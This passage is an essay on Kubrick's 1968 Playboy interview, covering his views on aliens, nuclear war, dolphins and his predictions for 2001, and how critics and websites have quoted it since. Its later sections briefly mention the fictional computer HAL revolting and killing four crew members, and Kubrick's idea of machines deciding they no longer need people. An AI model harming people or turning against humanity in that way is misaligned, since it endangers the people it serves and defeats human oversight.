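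Contact with aliens could do harm even if they meant well. Kubrick cited the psychologist Carl Jung's fear that it would leave people "without dreams", and the 1960 report to NASA, which described human societies falling apart after they met unfamiliar ones. He didn't accept that this would happen to humanity. He thought the public would lose interest after a week or two of excitement, and the United Nations would settle down to talks with the aliens.

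His other argument was that visitors would have no reason to attack. Anyone able to cross light years of space must have great control over matter and energy, so they would not need to steal gold, oil or coal, and he could hardly think of a nasty intention that would justify the journey. This is a good argument against robbery, but visitors might want to remove a future rival or take the planet. Kubrick himself mentioned "psychotic civilizations" that might want humans as slaves, gladiators or food. He also undermined his point about the journey later in the interview by saying that a race with a lifespan of millions of years might find a 10,000-year trip no more daunting than an afternoon in the park.

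### The bomb as a filter

Kubrick thought it virtually certain that every intelligent species eventually discovers nuclear energy and then either learns to live with it or destroys itself. He reasoned that any civilization that had lasted a few thousand years after the discovery must have learned to live with it. This gave him some comfort, because meeting such a civilization would prove that survival was possible and might give us "specific guidelines" for our own.

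This was a common line of thought at the time. Poole (2018), in *The Myth of Progress*, connects the early scientific search for alien radio signals with fears of nuclear war. Because the stars are so far apart, the search's supporters had to assume technological civilizations lasted tens of millions of years on average. Otherwise, few would exist at the same time and near enough to make contact. They therefore treated nuclear war as a danger of a species' adolescence. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that if the search found nothing, the most likely explanation was that societies commonly destroy themselves first.

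A civilization's survival after inventing nuclear weapons is some evidence of how it manages its own conflicts, but little evidence of how it treats outsiders. It could have survived because one faction conquered all the others. Civilizations that destroy themselves also weaken the argument from the number of stars, because they leave fewer for us to meet.

Kubrick was not confident that humanity would survive. Poole notes that on the jacket of the novel, Kubrick called space exploration just about the only thing the human race would turn to as an alternative to "blowing itself up". Paul Schrader, then a film student and later a director, attacked the film in September 1968. He quoted the end of the *Playboy* interview, where Kubrick says that from the Andromeda nebula our extinction would look like "a match flaring for a second in the heavens". Schrader found this pretentious and asked what,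 then, did have cosmic significance.

### Dyson's warning and the dolphins

Kubrick countered his own optimism by telling Norden, citing the physicist Freeman Dyson from memory, that intelligence might produce scattered groups of philosopher kings, or might be "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that sweeps across a galaxy. Dyson thought it as unscientific to assume that distant minds are wise and serene as to assume that they are murderous, and wanted searchers to prepare for both possibilities.

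If Dyson was right, Kubrick had no grounds for favouring the view that aliens are benevolent. Kubrick admitted that "we just can't be sure", but said the question made little practical difference, because any advanced civilization could have picked up our radio and television signals long ago. Few civilizations could have done so, since by 1968 the earliest regular broadcasts had travelled less than fifty light years in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. He also said that if others did not contact us, we must contact them, which goes against Dyson's warning.

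Kubrick's worry about dolphins provides some evidence, since it concerns how a technologically stronger species has treated another that may be intelligent. He relied on John Lilly, a NASA-funded researcher who believed that dolphins had an extensive language and might be as intelligent as humans. Kubrick saw learning to talk to them as practice for talking to aliens. He imagined that dolphins might devote their culture to poetry or abstract mathematics, since they had no thumbs to make things. But if the reports about the Navy's torpedoes were true, he said, "we may learn more about man through dolphins than the other way around".

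The dolphin case counts against the argument from the ant. Lilly believed dolphins were already talking, and people had reportedly responded by strapping explosives to them. The evidence is shaky. The Navy denied the experiments, and nobody has shown that dolphins have the kind of language Lilly expected, though they do use individual whistles somewhat like names. Still, Kubrick's worry doesn't depend on dolphins having a language, because a stronger species can fail to recognize a mind unlike its own, or recognize it and use it anyway.

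### Human life by 2001

Later in the interview, Norden asked what life might be like in 2001. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick’s 1968 predictions for the year 2001* says that much of Kubrick's answer has come true, which is too generous to his forecasts about human bodies and brains. In the extracts at Open Culture, Kubrick says that perhaps the greatest breakthrough by 2001 would be "the possibility that man may be able to eliminate old age". He hedged this heavily, but there is still no treatment known to stop ageing in people. Some drugs lengthen the lives of mice, and researchers have reversed some signs of ageing in mouse tissue by partly resetting its cells. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest verified human lifespan.

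Resetting cells is surprisingly close to what Kubrick had described to Kloman, which was reversing the chemical process that makes cells "forget what they are doing". In that interview, however, he expected human immortality to take a couple of hundred years.

Kubrick was bolder about freezing the dead, which he expected to be a major industry by 1978. The two forecasts fit together, because freezing was supposed to preserve people until medicine could revive and cure them. Feinberg, the physicist Kubrick cited on the speed of light, had made this case in *Physics and Life Prolongation* (1966). Feinberg admitted that scientists did not know whether ageing could be solved, but argued that reliable freezing and revival would let people already alive wait for the answer.

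Kubrick had apparently already tried the investment he was recommending. In *Kubrick kaput*, Robert Ettinger recalls that in the mid-1960s Kubrick gave friends dozens of copies of *The Prospect of Immortality*, Ettinger's book on freezing the dead. A biochemist named Ben Schloss then arranged a meeting in New York between Ettinger, Kubrick, some of Kubrick's rich friends and several doctors and specialists in low-temperature biology. The doctors and specialists said the idea would not work. Schloss later got a small sum from Kubrick for a company, but as Ettinger understood it, Schloss kept the money for himself. Kubrick's one stated reservation was about getting help quickly enough after a death: "You can't even get a plumber when you need him."

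Cryonics never became a major industry. SF Encyclopedia records that the Cryonics Society of California began freezing people in 1967, and that a power failure in 1981 thawed a number of bodies and led to a series of lawsuits. By 2026 a few companies and non-profit organizations were storing several hundred people, and nobody had revived any of them. Clinics routinely freeze and thaw human embryos, but embryos are tiny, and cooling a whole body evenly without damaging it is much harder. Kubrick died in 1999 without arranging to be frozen.

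Kubrick predicted that a machine "could directly program you" with knowledge, so that you might learn fluent German in twenty minutes. No such machine exists. Brain implants can now turn some paralysed people's neural signals into text or speech, and others can produce simple sensations. But adding a language would mean changing connections across much of the brain in ways nobody knows how to specify. Software can translate spoken German almost at once, which meets some of the same need, although the user doesn't learn the language.

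Kubrick also believed that by 2001 there would be chemicals that could "give wings to the mind" and enlarge perception beyond its evolved capacities, with no adverse physical, mental or genetic effects. Drugs that alter perception were already familiar in 1968, and doctors have since tested psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, as a treatment for depression, with some promising results. But it can cause severe anxiety and is risky for people prone to psychosis. It can also make people see patterns that aren't there, but no drug has been shown to let people perceive more of the world in the way Kubrick imagined.

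## How the interview has been quoted since 1968

### Schrader's attack

Shortly after the September *Playboy* came out, Schrader wrote that the interview confirmed his worst suspicions about *2001*, that the film was "pretentious and sophomoric, or worse yet, a put-on". His article appeared on 13 September 1968 in *Spectacle*, a periodical he had once edited.

Schrader thought Kubrick felt intellectually inadequate and wanted to impress people with how much he knew and how deeply he despaired. His criticism has some merit as a description of the style. When Norden asks Kubrick why he won't fly, Kubrick is calling man "a momentary microbe on a dust mote" within a paragraph. Forty-six years later, Open Culture concluded from the same style, with its quotations from Marshall McLuhan, Winston Churchill and Matthew Arnold, that Kubrick was "insanely well read".

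Schrader also complained that Kubrick demanded an immunity no other film had received. Kubrick wanted nobody to judge *2001* in words, yet he was happy to talk to *Playboy* at length and had put the caption "Dawn of Man" on the screen. The point about the caption is fair, but the rest of the complaint is weaker, because Kubrick declined to explain what the film meant and mostly discussed the real world with Norden. Schrader was also careless with his facts. He gave the film's length as 195 minutes, though it is 139 in the interview, and called the film "money-losing", though it was a big hit.

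The longest passage Schrader quoted compares human extinction to a match flaring. He heard self-importance in it, and said that Kubrick had thought about man's insignificance and succumbed to "a numbing sense of importance". But Kubrick says in the passage that our extinction would not matter on a cosmic scale, so Schrader is agreeing with him when he retorts that *2001* is as unimportant as anything else on that scale.

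Schrader also quoted Kubrick's remark that anyone who really thought about death and the cosmos would go mad or give in to futility. He left out Kubrick's next answer, that people can make their own meaning. That answer would have complicated his claim that Kubrick was grasping at outsized, mass-media solutions, since making one's own meaning is a fairly modest one.

Even where Schrader is right about the interview, it can't prove much about the film, because a director can talk pompously about a good film. Schrader partly conceded this when he warned against taking such interviews too seriously and suggested that Kubrick might be putting *Playboy* on. Although he thought HAL's revolt was the most interesting of the film's plots, he quoted nothing from the interview about machines.

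### Poirier's praise and later scholarship

Six years after Schrader accused Kubrick of hiding from critics who work in words, the literary critic Richard Poirier praised him for not sharing literary people's fear of technology. In *The Aesthetics of Radicalism*, an essay for *Partisan Review*, Poirier (1974) criticized radicals such as the novelist Norman Mailer and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse for disparaging technology. He thought one could support the radical cause and still believe that technology involves acts of imagination at least as powerful as those in the arts. He suspected that some of the hostility came from a cultural elite worried that the written word would lose its dominance.

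Poirier said he had found nothing among the radicals like Kubrick's "nice, open, brave remark" on whether machine intelligence is any less sacrosanct than biological intelligence. He passed over Kubrick's statement in the same passage that people would no longer understand such a computer, which is a reasonable ground for fear even in someone with no attachment to literature. The computer that prompted the remark also kills four people. Kubrick may have been brave to ask whether such a machine deserves consideration, but that doesn't make the radicals' worries foolish.

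Poirier gave no source for the remark, so his essay can't be counted as a use of the *Playboy* interview. But the essay shows that by 1974 a serious critic had found something in Kubrick's views on machines worth arguing with, though Schrader had not.

Other scholars quoted other interviews. In *Kubrick and His Discontents*, Feldmann argued that Kubrick rejected the Christian idea of God but believed that a civilization must be rooted in some idea of God. For Kubrick's own view, he quoted an interview in *The New York Times* in which Kubrick said he would be surprised if the universe were not full of higher intelligence. Kubrick's answer on the same subject in the *Playboy* interview is much longer and includes the "scientific definition of God". It would have supported Feldmann's argument at least as well.

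In December 1990, the journal *Computers and Society* published a six-page article by Mark Midbon, "Creation Machines: Stanley Kubrick's View of Computers". Judging by its title, it is the scholarly work most likely to have used Kubrick's remarks to Norden about machines, but it is not established whether it did.

### The revival online

Most people who have come across the interview in the past fifteen years probably read a few paragraphs of it on a website. On 26 July 2012, The Marginalian published the exchanges on flying and on whether life is worth living, taken from the 2001 collection of Kubrick's interviews. It introduced them as a meditation on purpose and mortality and linked them to Carl Jung's phrase about kindling a light in the darkness of mere being. The post contains nothing on computers or aliens, and God comes up only where Kubrick says religion no longer consoles people.

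The extract also makes it easy to misattribute a line by Henry David Thoreau. Kubrick says that "the mass of men lead lives of quiet desperation", and a few lines later introduces a line of verse with "to quote Arnold again". Nothing by Arnold comes before it in the extract, so a reader would naturally credit him with Thoreau's line. The earlier Arnold quotation was presumably in the passage that the post replaced with an ellipsis.

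*November 27, 1965* (2013), a later post on the same site, then called Brain Pickings, referred to "Kubrick's *Playboy* interview on mortality, the fear of flying, and the meaning of life". This describes the extract accurately, but not the whole interview.

That Eric Alper's *Read Stanley Kubrick’s Full Interview in Playboy Magazine From 1968* starts partway through the interview. It opens with Norden asking, "If life is so purposeless, do you feel it's worth living?", which plainly follows an earlier answer. Flashbak's headline refers to "God's Ferret of Fear", but Kubrick spoke of a ferret of fear in each man's chest and did not say it was God's.

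Open Culture published a quite different selection in 2014. Its writer, Jonathan Crow, thought Kubrick's vision of the year 2001 was the most interesting part of the interview, and he listed seven quotations so that readers could see what Kubrick had got right and wrong. He left out Norden's questions and nearly everything about the film. The headline includes the flat prediction that "Humanity Will Conquer Old Age", which Kubrick had called only a possibility.

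The last sentence in the list is the one about a robot-computer subculture, and Crow doesn't comment on it. He sums up Kubrick's future as "remarkably groovy", with plenty of sex, drugs and holographic television, which is hard to reconcile with machines deciding that they no longer need people. In the comments, Dick Hartzell quoted the sentence and connected it with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He believed Hawking favoured genetic engineering because humans would soon need an edge over machine intelligence. Another commenter, Paul, thought Kubrick was "just wildly guessing, with a large vocabulary", which is close to what Schrader had said in 1968.

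Open Culture reran the piece in 2022 with the same seven quotations and the same remark about grooviness, and added nothing about AI.

### *Sparks in the Dark*

For the fiftieth anniversary of *2001*, the Spanish director Pedro González Bermúdez turned the interview into an animated short, *2001: Sparks in the Dark*. According to TheTVDB's *2001 : Destellos en la oscuridad* (2019), the short came out on 12 May 2018, and the Spanish branch of the television channel Turner Classic Movies (TCM) was among its producers. Keir Dullea, who played Bowman in *2001*, voices Kubrick. View and Review lists Peter Prukl as Norden, the interviewer, whom *Playboy* had identified only as "Playboy".

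The published descriptions call the film a re-creation of the interview but don't list the passages it uses. Titlovi's *2001 Destellos en la oscuridad* gives the running time as twenty minutes, which is enough for about three thousand words at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute. The interview is probably about ten thousand words long, so González Bermúdez and his co-writer, Javier Morales Pérez, must have cut at least two-thirds of it.

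The film's title recalls the last line of the answer on meaning, "However vast the darkness, we must supply our own light", and the match that blazes in the darkness at the end of the interview. This faintly suggests that the film includes one or both passages, but it doesn't indicate whether the film includes the sentence on machines.

### Which passages people choose

Among the examples that quote the *Playboy* interview itself, Kubrick's answers about death and the meaning of life appear most often. Schrader, The Marginalian, Flashbak and That Eric Alper quote from them. Only Open Culture quotes the sentence on machines. Flashbak mentions the "scientific definition of God" in its introduction, but the exchanges it prints as text are about death and meaning.

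These numbers are too small to support a ranking, and they aren't independent. Flashbak took its text from The Marginalian, and That Eric Alper's post may go back to the same extract. Apart from the copies, only two people chose the passages on death and meaning, and Schrader did so to mock them. A different set of examples could also change the result for Kubrick's answer about God. People trying to interpret the film often quote that answer because it is one of the few places where he says what is at the heart of the film.

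The machine sentence is probably quoted less often because it is short, heavily hedged, and doesn't mention HAL. The answer on meaning makes sense to someone who has never seen the film, and it ends on a line that people want to repeat.

### Which interview AI writers use

Anyone who wants Kubrick's opinion of intelligent machines will find more to quote in the Gelmis interview than in the Playboy one. In the undated article *Stanley Kubrick’s astute prediction regarding the future of AI*, Far Out says that recent breakthroughs and worries about AI make his predictions "all the more prescient", and cites what he told Gelmis about HAL. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL*, published fifty-four years after the film, uses the same interview. Both articles credit it correctly.

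One of the two articles dates the conversation to a year after the film's release, and the other to 1968. Both are partly right, since Gelmis worked on the interview in both years.

The second article, Far Out, makes a more serious mistake when it says that Kubrick himself saw emotional machines as "inevitable". He obviously sympathized with that belief, but he had attributed it to computer theorists. Because Far Out omits them, readers get a film director's prediction instead of a report of expert opinion that they could check.

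No clear case has turned up of a writer crediting the Gelmis remarks to *Playboy*, or the *Playboy* remarks to Gelmis. The documented errors are smaller, such as the misspelling of Norden's name, extracts labelled as the full interview, and the missing theorists. The phrase "Playboy interview" has still caused some ambiguity, because Moravec uses it for a piece involving Ian Watson, one of the writers who worked for Kubrick on *A.I.* Someone who searched for Kubrick, *Playboy* and artificial intelligence could easily find Watson's recollections and mistake them for the 1968 interview. Moravec quotes Kloman for Kubrick's own words on people turning into machines, although Kubrick told Norden much the same thing about aliens.

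Articles about AI still regularly mention HAL, but they usually don't quote what Kubrick said in *Playboy*. Greenbaum (2026), in *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026*, uses HAL to represent the old idea that AI would think for itself and turn against humanity. Dean (2026), a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote *Science on Screen* to accompany a showing of the film, and asks how Kubrick could foresee voice assistants and autonomous vehicles. She looks for the answer in the history of her field, starting with cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of systems that act, measure the result and adjust. She argues that the intellectual foundations of AI were in place well before Kubrick made his film, which would mean that his foresight owed a good deal to the experts he listened to.

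Shelidon's essay *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, also from 2026, quotes Kubrick on nuclear weapons. The quotation comes from Bernstein's 1966 profile, by way of a book by Piers Bizony. In it, Kubrick says that the longer the bomb exists without going off, the better people become at denying it. The essay extends this to AI and argues that HAL is dangerous because it obeys contradictory orders too faithfully. This reading of the film is close to Clarke's explanation in the novel, but the quotation about the bomb doesn't show that Kubrick held it. He told Gelmis that HAL could not accept its own fallibility, which points to a different fault.

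The interviews would have been most useful to Szczerbakiewicz (2026), whose article *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy* considers whether HAL is a hostile AI assistant. He asks whether Kubrick shared the fear that a superintelligent machine could dominate humanity. He finds it hard to tell from *2001* alone, so he turns to Kubrick's plans for *A.I.*, a story about a robot boy, but admits that nobody can know what Kubrick's version would have been like. The sentence in *Playboy* is more direct evidence. It shows that in 1968 Kubrick could imagine machines dispensing with people and considered this a remote possibility.

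Readers may soon be more likely to confuse Gelmis's interviews with Kubrick. Cinema Sentries' *TCM and Criterion Present Rare Stanley Kubrick Interview in Full* (2026) reports that TCM will release one of them in full on 7 January 2027, as a bonus episode of its podcast *The Plot Thickens*. That interview dates from 1972, around the time of *A Clockwork Orange*, and covers actors, football and Kubrick's pets, among other topics. The remarks about HAL come from the earlier interview, so anyone who cites "the Gelmis interview" will need to give the year.
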